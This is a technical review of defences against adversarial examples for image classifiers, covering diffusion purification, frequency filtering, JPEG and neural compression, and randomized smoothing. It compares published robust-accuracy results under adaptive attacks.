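How much of a perturbation survives denoising depends on its frequency. On a 32×32 grid, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical amplitude of 8 at every frequency. If an image has amplitudes of 100, 10 and 2 at a low, a middle and a high frequency, a Wiener filter multiplies them by 0.99, 0.61 and 0.06. A perturbation at the low frequency therefore survives almost unchanged, while a diffusion model replaces nearly everything at the high frequency with detail it generates. Adding more noise extends this replacement to lower frequencies, which removes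 more of the perturbation but also more of the image.

### How much noise to add

Pei and colleagues measured this trade-off for DiffPure on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and PGD with a budget of 4/255. The second column below gives t* converted to the 0–1 scale, assuming the usual noise schedule, and the last column gives robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| t* | Equivalent σ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
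|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 1.01 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 68% |

Robust accuracy peaks at t* = 0.3. The last column suggests that it then falls because the noise destroys too much of the images' content, so the system can classify fewer of them. On the images it can still classify, the attack is no more successful at 0.4 than at 0.3.

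The noise level at which robust accuracy peaks depends on the test. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) varied the number of noise steps on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 300, out of a possible 1,000. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then declined. In *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), more noise also lowered clean accuracy, but robust accuracy kept rising over the range tested.

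The amount of noise seems to matter more than its type. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) disturbed adversarial images with Gaussian noise, uniform noise, frequency-based compression, colour reduction or compression by matrix factorisation, then classified them without using a denoiser. Each method raised accuracy from 0% under attack to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, and each worked best when it moved the image about the same ℓ2 distance.

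Two of these disturbances are random and three are not, so randomness doesn't explain why they undid the attacks. The attacks also didn't account for the defence, and they used the smallest perturbation that would work, which leaves an image only just inside the wrong class. Almost any disturbance of the right size can move such an image back out. Dziedzic and Krishnan point out that an attacker can respond with a slightly larger perturbation.

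Adaptive attacks removed most of the benefit. Frequency-based compression gave up to 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against one non-adaptive attack, but 0% once the attacker accounted for the compression. The attacker didn't need to know which disturbance the defender used. Perturbations computed against Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended with Gaussian noise to 23.8%. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that noise gives almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the classifier was trained with it. Diffusion purification avoids that training by cleaning the image before classification.

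### Why testing is hard

DiffPure looked very strong at first. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.02% accuracy on clean images. The robust accuracy was about five percentage points above that of the best comparable adversarially trained classifier. When the perturbations were computed without the defence, accuracy was 89.58%, so they had no visible effect. Both accuracies under attack come from 512 test images, so chance can move them by a couple of percentage points.

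Randomness is one reason to distrust such figures. DiffPure uses different noise on each run, so the gradient from one run may not show how to raise the loss on the next. Testers therefore average the gradient over many runs, typically 20, but the average can still be a poor guide, which weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

The other reason is that the computation is long, and computing an exact gradient in the ordinary way requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory, whereas DiffPure takes about 100. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate results by solving a second equation instead of storing them. The method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They checked it on a simple Gaussian example and also found that smaller solver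 steps hardly changed DiffPure's robust accuracy.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with gradients computed through a shorter reverse process, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps and fits into memory. These gradients only approximate those of the real defence, but they made the same PGD attack much stronger, leaving 46.84% accuracy compared with 74.38% using adjoint gradients. AutoAttack, which is less suited to randomised defences, left 63.60%.

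Li and colleagues then computed exact gradients by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. They used a larger classifier, for which Lee and Kim had reported 51.13% accuracy. With 200 steps of PGD and 20 runs per step, accuracy was 45.83%. Doubling the steps or the runs made no real difference.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Reported by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, computed without the defence | Nie and colleagues | 89.6% |
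| BPDA, approximate gradients | Nie and colleagues | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 70.6% |
| PGD, gradients from a shorter reverse process | Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| PGD, exact gradients | Li and colleagues | 45.8% |

(Pei and colleagues' comparison table gives 56.84% where Lee and Kim have 46.84%. This looks like a copying error, since the clean accuracy is identical.)

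Diffusion purification's accuracy of about 46% is still far from zero, so it has fared much better than the denoisers that Athalye and Carlini or Gu and Rigazio attacked. DISCO failed when tested the same way. Its accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests was 47.18% under BPDA, but direct gradients reduced it to 0%.

Adversarial training now compares more favourably with DiffPure. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in Lee and Kim's comparison reached 66.0% accuracy, almost 20 percentage points more than DiffPure. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the two approaches were about equal, at 39.1% and 38.7%. Lee and Kim also found that purifying images before an adversarially trained classifier reduced accuracy, from 69.0% without purification to 58.2% with 100 noise steps and 53.0% with 200, whereas Nie and colleagues had found that it helped.

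Lee and Kim also tested guidance, which keeps the purified image similar to the input to preserve its content. The strictest version raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8%, but cut robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%. Under BPDA, the two versions had shown almost the same robust accuracy, at 75.2% and 74.0%. The drop makes sense because the input includes the perturbation, so keeping the purified image close to the input also helps preserve the perturbation.

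Adding noise and denoising several times in a row worked better. Lee and Kim used eight rounds, with little noise in the first few and more in the last two. This raised robust accuracy to 55.8% on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But eight rounds also make exact gradients harder to compute, so part of the gain could again come from a weaker test.

### Randomness and compression

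Nie and colleagues saw randomness as part of the defence. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. In Li and colleagues' stronger test, the random process scored 45.83% and a deterministic one 41.21%. The score for the random process has dropped by about 25 percentage points since 2022, while the deterministic score has hardly changed. Most of the random process's original advantage probably came from the attack failing to find good gradients.

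When Li and colleagues replaced the 100 deterministic steps with one, robust accuracy stayed at 41.41%, with 91.80% on clean images. A single step amounts to adding noise and applying an ordinary Gaussian denoiser once. The long reverse process therefore adds little robustness against a strong attack.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, took the opposite view and maximised the randomness. They increased the share of fresh noise in each reverse step from 0 to 100%, and robust accuracy rose throughout. They interpreted this as a more robust defence. But more randomness also makes gradients noisier, so the same curve would appear if the attack were getting weaker and the defence were no more robust. Lee and Kim's results at the same noise level, 200 steps, don't show the expected gain. Their random process scored 50.4% and their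 deterministic one 51.3%.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tried to separate real robustness from the effect of randomness. They first tested whether purification works by moving an adversarial image back towards the clean one, and found that it moves the image further away. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance between PGD images and the clean images rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The largest change to any value grew from 0.03 to 0.32, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The ℓ2 distance also increased with the deterministic process, to 2.81, and when the images contained uniform noise instead of an attack.

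The increase comes mostly from invented detail. When Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly with different noise, the outputs lay an average of 3.28 from their centre. When they held the noise fixed and varied the input within a radius of about 1, the average distance was 0.24. The model's noise caused about 170 times as much variance as changing the input did.

With the noise fixed, the model therefore shrinks differences between nearby inputs to about a quarter of their length, which removes about 94% of their energy. Liu and Wei call this compression and report that its amount predicts how much robustness remains when the noise is fixed. Most of the invented detail need not affect the classifier's output, just as the extra pixel noise from Liao and colleagues' output-guided denoiser did not.

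Compression is uneven, which limits the protection it gives. According to Liu and Wei, diffusion models compress changes that lead away from realistic images and largely preserve changes from one realistic image to another. The Gaussian denoisers that Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied behaved similarly, with gains close to 1 along contours.

Liu and Wei attribute the rest of the measured robustness to randomness. An attack that averages over many noise draws points in a somewhat different direction from the best attack on any single draw. The wider the angle between them, the more robust the system appears. Liu and Wei regard this part as gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing the harmful perturbations. They find that averaging over draws does not eliminate it.

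They also cite another team's test in which the attacker knew the random draws in advance, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8%. Most deployed systems face a weaker attacker, because fresh random numbers can stay secret. But knowing the draws can only help the attacker, so the two results give a rough range for DiffPure's accuracy against the best possible attack that doesn't know them. It is at most about 46% and probably at least about 17%.

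### Attacks on amplitude and phase

If a denoiser keeps low frequencies, low-frequency perturbations should be the hardest to purify. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) tested DiffPure on ImageNet, with t* = 0.15, against attacks that change an image's Fourier amplitudes, its phases, its pixel values or a combination of these. The perturbations for a ResNet-50 had most of their energy at high frequencies, while those for two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, were mainly at middle and low frequencies.

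Purification restored much of the lost accuracy for all three classifiers. It helped the transformers more than the ResNet-50, although the perturbations used against the transformers lay at lower frequencies. Amerehi and Healy report an average improvement of up to 772% relative to the accuracy under attack, equivalent to a rise from 7% to 61%. On clean images, purification lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for the ResNet-50, 5.6 for ViT-B and 6.8 for Swin-B.

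The results against oblivious attacks are encouraging, but they don't show whether low frequencies are a weak point. These attacks maximise a loss that includes the classifier but not the purifier. They also minimise the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, so even an imperfect purifier may leave too little of it to change the classifier's prediction. An adaptive attack would be a better test of the theory because it could concentrate the perturbation in the low frequencies that the purifier preserves.

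### Training the purifier on adversarial images

Li and colleagues observe that noised clean and noised adversarial images remain different at any usable noise level. An ordinary diffusion model has only learned to turn noised clean images back into clean ones, so their own defence, ADBM, fine-tunes the model to recover clean images from noised adversarial ones.

During training, the image at time t is

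√α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · η + c(t) · δ

with

c(t) = α(t*) · (1 − α(t)) / (√α(t) · (1 − α(t*)))

At the starting time t*, the perturbation's coefficient c equals √α(t*), so the whole perturbation is present, scaled by the same factor as the image. By time 0, the perturbation is gone. With t* = 0.1, c falls from 0.95 at the start to about 0.26 halfway through. The network learns to estimate the Gaussian noise and the remaining perturbation together, so each reverse step removes some of both.

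Li and colleagues computed the perturbations with three steps of PGD against the denoiser and a fixed classifier, with a budget of 8/255. They held the noise level and the noise draw constant while computing each perturbation. When they varied either, or left the classifier out, ADBM's average accuracy fell from 53.5% to about 50%. Fine-tuning took about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

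ADBM was tested on CIFAR-10 against an adaptive PGD attack with three kinds of perturbation budget, but trained with only the ℓ∞ budget. The last column shows results for a classifier that was also adversarially trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but tested with AutoAttack.

| Attack | DiffPure | ADBM | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 70.7% |
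| ℓ1, budget 12 | 44.3% | 49.6% | 8.5% |
| ℓ2, budget 1 | 60.8% | 63.3% | 29.0% |

ADBM keeps its gain on perturbations it had not trained on, whereas the denoisers in the previous section lost much of theirs. One likely reason is that the added noise hides regular features of the training perturbations, such as evenly spaced step sizes, which a denoiser could otherwise learn. The gain is modest, though, and the figures vary by about two percentage points between runs, so the improvement under the ℓ2 attack could be partly chance.

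Li and colleagues also prove that ADBM would remove perturbations perfectly if its training loss reached zero. The loss can't reach zero in practice because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy input, and no denoiser can determine which one did.

### One attack against many purifiers

Attackers often don't know which purifier a system uses, and diffusion purification seemed to work well in that case. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on the undefended classifier for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and passed the perturbed images through each purifier. Accuracy was 91.5% with DiffPure and 92.9% with ADBM. Attacks that could only query the system and see its outputs were slightly less successful than these transferred perturbations.

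In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on a diffusion purifier with a fast deterministic reverse process instead of on the bare classifier. They then tested the perturbations, unchanged, on eight other defences, including DiffPure, several newer diffusion purifiers, JPEG compression and simple filters. With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.4% of the images that every system had classified correctly before the attack. The average includes the simple filters, so it does not give the success rate against diffusion purifiers alone.

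All the systems in this test used the same classifier, which could explain some of the transfer. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier can't explain most of the transfer, because perturbations computed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion purifiers. They also developed a way to map each defence's sensitivity to adversarial changes, even when the defence has no usable gradient, and found that similar defences had aligned maps.

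If the purifiers preserve similar directions, that would explain their shared sensitivity. Diffusion purifiers are trained on similar photographs with the same kind of noise, so they should preserve similar changes as part of a realistic image. Hiding which purifier is used, or switching between several at random, would then offer less protection than it appears to, since an attacker can develop an attack on a public model.

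## Defences that filter or protect chosen frequencies

A low-pass filter takes the Fourier transform of an image, sets every frequency outside a block around the lowest one to zero, and transforms the result back. On a CIFAR-10 image, a filter with a block 15 frequencies wide keeps 225 of the 1,024 entries, so it removes 78% of the energy of a perturbation with a flat spectrum, but none of the energy of a perturbation that lies entirely inside the block.

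JPEG compression filters frequencies less sharply. It divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The steps are mostly larger for finer patterns. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the block's average and 99 for the finest pattern.

A short calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, shows what rounding does to changes of at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. Brightening a whole block by 4 raises the strength of its average by 32, which is exactly two steps, so the change survives intact. The finest pattern within the same limit reaches a strength of only about 26, roughly a quarter of its step, and rounding usually removes it. (It can also enlarge a change. If the image's own value lies close to the point where rounding switches,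 a tiny nudge moves it by a whole step.)

Early results looked good. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, recount that Guo and colleagues considered JPEG a very effective defence, until Shin and Song made the compression differentiable and bypassed it entirely. Räber and colleagues ran both kinds of test themselves on ImageNet:

| Accuracy with JPEG compression | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
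|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 70.3% | 74.8% |
| PGD computed without the defence, 4/255 | 65.7% | 36.9% |
| PGD computed without the defence, 8/255 | 60.8% | 15.3% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.04% |

JPEG compression stopped most oblivious attacks on the ResNet-50 but far fewer on the vision transformer. This may be because attacks on transformers rely on lower frequencies, as Chen and colleagues concluded, but nobody measured the spectra here. JPEG compression protected neither classifier against adaptive attacks.

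Compressing the image many times in a row doesn't help either. Räber and colleagues put 50 rounds of JPEG compression in front of a ResNet-50. Accuracy was 67.9% when they computed the perturbation through all 50 rounds but 7.1% when they computed it through just one, so the extra rounds had only made the gradients less useful for the attack.

Yin and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust low-pass filters. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 model made many errors when they added stripes of almost any frequency to the images, so an attacker could still use the frequencies that a filter must keep for the classifier to work. They also trained a model with a filter 15 frequencies wide in front of it. It did better than an ordinary model on noisy and blurred images, but worse on images with fog or altered contrast, where the disturbance lies mostly at low frequencies.

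This argument is good but incomplete. The stripes exceeded a budget of 8/255, so they don't show that a small low-frequency perturbation would be enough.

### Perturbations confined to low frequencies

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested this directly on ImageNet. It restricted perturbations to chosen DCT frequencies and compared four sets of equal size: the lowest, the middle, the highest and a random selection. In the main comparison, the low-frequency set contained the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, about 18% of the total.

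Sharma and colleagues attacked NASNet, which was undefended, and an adversarially trained network. They tested the second network alone and behind each of the four best preprocessing defences from the 2017 NIPS contest, including the winning output-guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues. They computed the perturbations on three other networks together, trained either ordinarily or adversarially, without the defences. The table gives the share of 1,000 images for which a ten-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 succeeded.

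| Target | Ordinary sources, all frequencies | Ordinary sources, low only | Adversarially trained sources, all frequencies | Adversarially trained sources, low only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended NASNet | 70% | 65% | 19% | 62% |
| Adversarially trained network | 18% | 46% | 13% | 60% |
| Same, with output-guided denoiser | 21% | 48% | 6% | 60% |
| Same, with random resizing and padding | 20% | 43% | 13% | 55% |
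| Same, with shear, shift, zoom and rotation | 20% | 46% | 16% | 54% |
| Same, with median filter | 24% | 43% | 18% | 59% |

The denoiser cut the attack success rate from 13% to 6% for unrestricted perturbations from adversarially trained networks, but the defended network was about as vulnerable to low-frequency ones as the undefended network.

A smaller search space can't explain the result, because perturbations restricted to middle, high or random frequencies did worse than the low-frequency ones in every setting.

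When both the source networks and the target were ordinarily trained, restricting perturbations to low frequencies lowered the success rate from 70% to 65%. In a direct attack on NASNet, low-frequency perturbations also did worse than unrestricted ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that low-frequency perturbations are not more harmful in general. These perturbations work against the defences, including adversarial training, because the defences had mainly reduced weaknesses at other frequencies.

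CIFAR-10 was another exception. Against the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, at 8/255, the attack's success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 37.0% with only the lowest 8×8 and 26.5% with only the lowest 4×4. The model's error rate without an attack was 12.9%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small images don't have a rich enough range of frequencies. Another possible reason is that perturbations for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models already lie mostly at low frequencies, so restricting them to those frequencies offers little benefit.

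The test shows that success against ordinary perturbations is weak evidence of robustness within the same ℓ∞ budget. It doesn't show that invisible low-frequency perturbations defeat these defences, because the ImageNet budget of 16/255 is large by current standards. People could see the low-frequency perturbations at that size, although they could still recognise the images.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) reports an independent sign of the same weakness. Drawing an attack's random trial changes from low-frequency patterns raised its success rate within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%, although the target had no defence.

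### A filter fitted to one network

A defender can measure which frequencies perturbations occupy and filter those out, rather than assume that they are high. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (Kapoor, Bär and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. The experiments used the Cityscapes collection of street scenes and two networks, ICNet and FCN.

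The absolute spectra of the perturbations for ICNet, averaged over 2,975 training images, showed a regular grid of peaks, which Gaussian noise would not produce. The grid appeared for nearly every image and for all types of attack, and changing the budget or the number of steps made little difference. For FCN, the pattern was a box, and it was just as consistent.

The network's layers seem to cause the grid. ICNet resizes its data at six points, and an attack's gradient passes backwards through all of them. When Kapoor and colleagues used more advanced resizing methods, the grid became fainter.

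Kapoor and colleagues used a Wiener filter as their defence, with the measured power of the perturbation in place of the noise power. They calculated the gain at each frequency for every training image, then averaged it over the images and six attacks to get one fixed filter.

The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over classes. The filter raised this score under attack by about 6 percentage points for ICNet and 3 for FCN, and lowered it on clean images by only 0.5 points. A filter fitted to one attack did slightly better against all six, with gains of about 8 points for ICNet and 3.4 for FCN. This filter had therefore not overfitted to its attack, unlike several of the trained denoisers.

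The filter had been fitted to its network, though. A filter that suppresses ICNet's grid can't be expected to suppress FCN's box, so a defender would have to fit a new one for every network, and perhaps again after changing a single layer. Kapoor and colleagues don't report using one network's filter to protect the other. Their finding also suggests that an attacker could evade the filter by computing a perturbation on a different network and relying on it to transfer, because that perturbation would have the other network's pattern, which the filter was not built to remove.

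The filter also beat the other individual denoising methods in a white-box test with BPDA. The test doesn't show how the filter performs in the worst case, because an attacker can compute the exact gradient of a fixed linear filter instead of approximating it.

### FreqPure keeps the lowest frequencies

FreqPure, the diffusion purification method of Pei and colleagues, protects a few low frequencies of the input and lets the diffusion model replace the rest, rather than trying to find the perturbation's frequencies. They chose this design because they measured that relative damage rises with frequency. As discussed earlier, Gaussian noise would produce the same pattern.

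The method starts by adding Gaussian noise, like DiffPure, and changes only the reverse process. At step k, it first estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, xₖ:

x̂ = (xₖ − √(1 − αₖ) · η̂) / √αₖ

where η̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. It then splits the transforms of x̂ and of the possibly attacked input into amplitudes and phases. With D for the distance from the lowest frequency, the new amplitude is

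A′ = A_input if D < D_A, and A_x̂ otherwise

and the new phase is

P′ = P_x̂ limited to the range P_input ± r if D < D_P, and P_x̂ otherwise

The inverse transform of A′ and P′ gives a corrected estimate x̂′. The next image is a weighted sum of this estimate and the current image, plus fresh noise:

xₖ₋₁ = (√αₖ₋₁ · βₖ · x̂′ + √(1 − βₖ) · (1 − αₖ₋₁) · xₖ) / (1 − αₖ) + noise

Pei and colleagues treat phase more cautiously because they found that attacks damage it at all frequencies. They write that copying the phase outright would preserve the perturbation.

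The best settings on CIFAR-10 were D_A = 3, D_P = 2 and r = 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). On a 32×32 grid, these settings protect 25 of the 1,024 amplitudes in each colour channel and restrict nine phases, far fewer frequencies than most low-pass filters keep.

Here are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the classifier WideResNet-28-10, including the adversarially trained classifier that did best under PGD in Pei and colleagues' comparison:

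| Defence | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim's repeated purification | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| FreqPure | 92.19% | 59.39% | 77.35% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 87.51% | 66.01% | 62.76% |

FreqPure's 59.39% accuracy under PGD is the better estimate of its worst-case accuracy, because each attack gives only an upper bound and PGD's is the lower of the two. AutoAttack is normally at least as strong as PGD, and it was stronger against the adversarially trained classifier. Against FreqPure, however, it left accuracy 18 percentage points higher than PGD did, which suggests that the defence's randomness made AutoAttack less effective.

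Even 59.39% may be too high, because the PGD attack used Lee and Kim's approximate gradients, and exact gradients later lowered DiffPure's score. Pei and colleagues caution that their method, like earlier ones, is hard to evaluate because its gradients are hard to compute accurately and quickly.

On ImageNet at 4/255, FreqPure reached 59.77% accuracy under PGD with a ResNet-50, a large improvement over the 48.24% that the best DiffPure setting reached under the same kind of test.

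Pei and colleagues also switched off each part of the method in turn, but only under AutoAttack:

| Parts in use | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.79% | 71.68% |
| Amplitude only | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| Phase only | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Both | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Copying amplitudes accounts for the whole gain in robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Limiting the phase restores the lost clean accuracy. I expect neither step to remove a perturbation by itself, since both bring back information from the attacked image.

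Anchoring the image may stop an attack from steering the reconstruction, or it may only make good gradients harder to find. We can't tell which explanation is right by testing with AutoAttack alone.

### An attack on the protected frequencies

A wave that completes one cycle across a CIFAR-10 image, with a height of 8/255, fits the usual budget and has an amplitude of about 16. If the image has an amplitude of 100 at that frequency, the attacked amplitude can be anything from 84 to 116, and FreqPure copies it exactly at every step. The wave can also turn the phase by up to 9 degrees. The correct phase is then still within the permitted range, but only the diffusion model can move the image towards it. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.)

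Whether such a change matters depends on the classifier. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Yin and colleagues tested was least sensitive at the very lowest frequencies, which is a good sign for FreqPure. The adversarially trained model that Sharma and colleagues tested was more vulnerable. Perturbations in the lowest 4×4 DCT frequencies (up to 1.5 cycles across the image) succeeded on 26.5% of images, and those in the lowest 8×8 (up to 3.5 cycles) succeeded on 37.0%. FreqPure's limit of 3 cycles lies between the upper ends of these two ranges.

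Pei and colleagues report no test with perturbations confined to the frequencies that FreqPure protects. Their PGD attack could change those frequencies, but it could find the best perturbation there only if its approximate gradients were in the right direction. Such a test is worth running because Lee and Kim found that guidance, which also keeps the purified image close to the input, failed under a stronger attack.

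### MANI-Pure changes the added noise

MANI-Pure, by Huang and colleagues, combines FreqPure's reverse process with a different way of adding noise. The aim is to add more noise at frequencies where the image is weak, which Huang and colleagues consider most vulnerable, and less where it is strong. The method divides the spectrum of the input into bands, calculates the average amplitude Mᵢ in each, and gives the band a weight of

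wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + c)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Eight bands worked best, with γ between 1.6 and 1.8. At γ = 1.6, a band with an amplitude of 2 gets about 520 times the weight of a band with an amplitude of 100.

An inverse Fourier transform then turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel, and the method multiplies Gaussian noise η by this map before adding it:

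xₜ = √α(t) · x_input + √(1 − α(t)) · (W ⊙ η)

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel.

This formula doesn't do what the method intends. The noise values remain independent of one another after the multiplication, so the expected squared amplitude of W ⊙ η is

Σ W(a, b)²

at every frequency. The noise is stronger at some pixels than at others, but its average spectrum is still flat. To vary the noise by frequency, the method would have to multiply the transform of the noise by the weights and then transform the result back. The software may differ from the printed formula, but as written, the results don't test noise targeted at particular frequencies.

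Huang and colleagues tested each part on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Their main classifier was CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions:

| Parts in use | Clean | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.52% | 85.55% |
| Weighted noise only | 87.30% | 86.33% |
| FreqPure only | 91.77% | 90.17% |
| Both | 94.14% | 91.02% |

Most of the improvement comes from FreqPure. Adding the weighted noise to FreqPure raises robust accuracy by 0.85 percentage points, or about four images. The comparison without FreqPure is also uncertain, because the first two rows match the scores that the paper reports elsewhere for two different baseline methods.

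The PGD attack seems to have been weak. The first row matches DiffPure, which lost only one percentage point under PGD here but about half its accuracy in the stronger tests by Li and colleagues. BPDA also lowered accuracy more than PGD did, to 88.67% for the full method, even though its gradients are approximate. The supposedly more exact gradients used for PGD were therefore probably faulty, and the scores around 90% can't be compared with those of adversarially trained classifiers.

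With WideResNet-28-10, MANI-Pure reached 61.32% under PGD and 78.69% under AutoAttack, slightly above FreqPure. But Huang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps, whereas the FreqPure scores in their table are the same as those Pei and colleagues obtained with 200. They justify ten steps with a test in which more steps hardly changed the accuracy of purification methods. However, their PGD seems to have had poor gradients, so extra steps would be expected to make little difference even if the defences were weak. MANI-Pure protects low frequencies in the same way as FreqPure, but Huang and colleagues report no test with perturbations confined to those frequencies.

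### Compression that invents detail

Räber and colleagues also tested neural-network compressors, which are fast enough for much longer attacks. One of them, CRDR, processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion method takes more than an hour.

The study separates two goals of compression. Distortion is the difference between a reconstruction and its original. Realism is how closely reconstructions as a group resemble natural images, whether or not their details are correct. A compressor with low distortion but little realism tends to produce blurry leaves, while a realistic one invents plausible leaf texture. The training loss combines both goals with the size of the compressed file:

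L = size + λ · distortion − β · realism

In CRDR and another compressor, MRIC, the user can adjust β. Two further compressors, Hyperprior and HiFiC, form a pair with low and high realism. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 under the strongest attack tried at 4/255:

| Compressor | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% |
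| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% |

Longer attacks reduced these scores, but CRDR was still more accurate at high realism than at low. With PGD at 4/255, its accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 19.2% after 400 at high realism, and from 16.2% to 7.7% at low realism. Some of that advantage comes from better clean accuracy, which was 62.0% at high realism and 46.1% at low. But after 400 steps, CRDR also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy at high realism (31%) than at low (17%).

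Räber and colleagues argue that realism makes a defence more robust without hiding its gradients. They found that the loss was about equally uneven at both settings. But in their own tests at 8/255, PGD reduced the realistic version of CRDR to 24.3% accuracy using that version's own gradients, but to 21.2% using gradients from a less realistic setting. Against the least realistic version, PGD worked best with that version's own gradients. Realism therefore seems to hide some gradient information, though too little to explain the whole difference in robustness.

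The benefit also disappeared when Räber and colleagues put the realistic CRDR in front of eleven leading adversarially trained ImageNet models. Accuracy under attack fell for every model, in one case from 62.0% to 57.1% at 4/255.

Frequency could explain part of the benefit of realism, but the study includes no frequency analysis. Removing high frequencies can't be the whole explanation, because MRIC can reconstruct an image as either blurry or realistic at the same file size, and the realistic version was more robust. The two versions differ in the detail that the decoder adds. Much of that detail is probably fine texture, so a realistic compressor may replace the high frequencies of an attacked image, much as a diffusion model does. Blurry reconstructions might also be easier to attack because the classifier wasn't trained on such images.

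The perturbations that succeeded against CRDR followed the structure of the image and changed mainly the edges of objects, instead of spreading evenly like noise. An edge contains many frequencies, so a compressor that preserves edges can let a perturbation through without preserving any particular frequency band. To find out how much frequency matters, one would have to compare the spectra of the changes that survive compression at each level of realism.

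## Guarantees from Gaussian denoising: randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the mismatch between adversarial perturbations and a denoiser's Gaussian training noise, because its guarantee depends only on how well a system classifies images with added Gaussian noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version of this guarantee that most later work uses.

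The method starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier. It adds fresh Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image x, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most common label. The resulting smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest

Suppose there are only two classes, and f gives the winning class to a share p of all possible noisy copies. Then g keeps its answer under every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

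R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With more than two classes, the formula gives a valid radius if p is above one half.

### Why only the length matters

Adding a perturbation δ to the image shifts every noisy copy by δ. The winning class loses its majority if the shift moves too many copies out of the region where f chooses that class. Since p does not determine the shape of this region, Cohen and colleagues worked out which shape would be worst.

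The shift multiplies the probability density of a noisy image z by

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²))

This factor depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. In the worst case, f therefore chooses the winning class for the copies that lie furthest back along δ, and the boundary of the region is flat and at right angles to δ. The region holds a share p of the original cloud, so its boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the shift, the winning class keeps a share of

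Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The only property of the perturbation that affects this result is its length. Its frequency spectrum, its relation to the image and the attacker's knowledge of the defence make no difference. The radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from p alone, because a classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond it.

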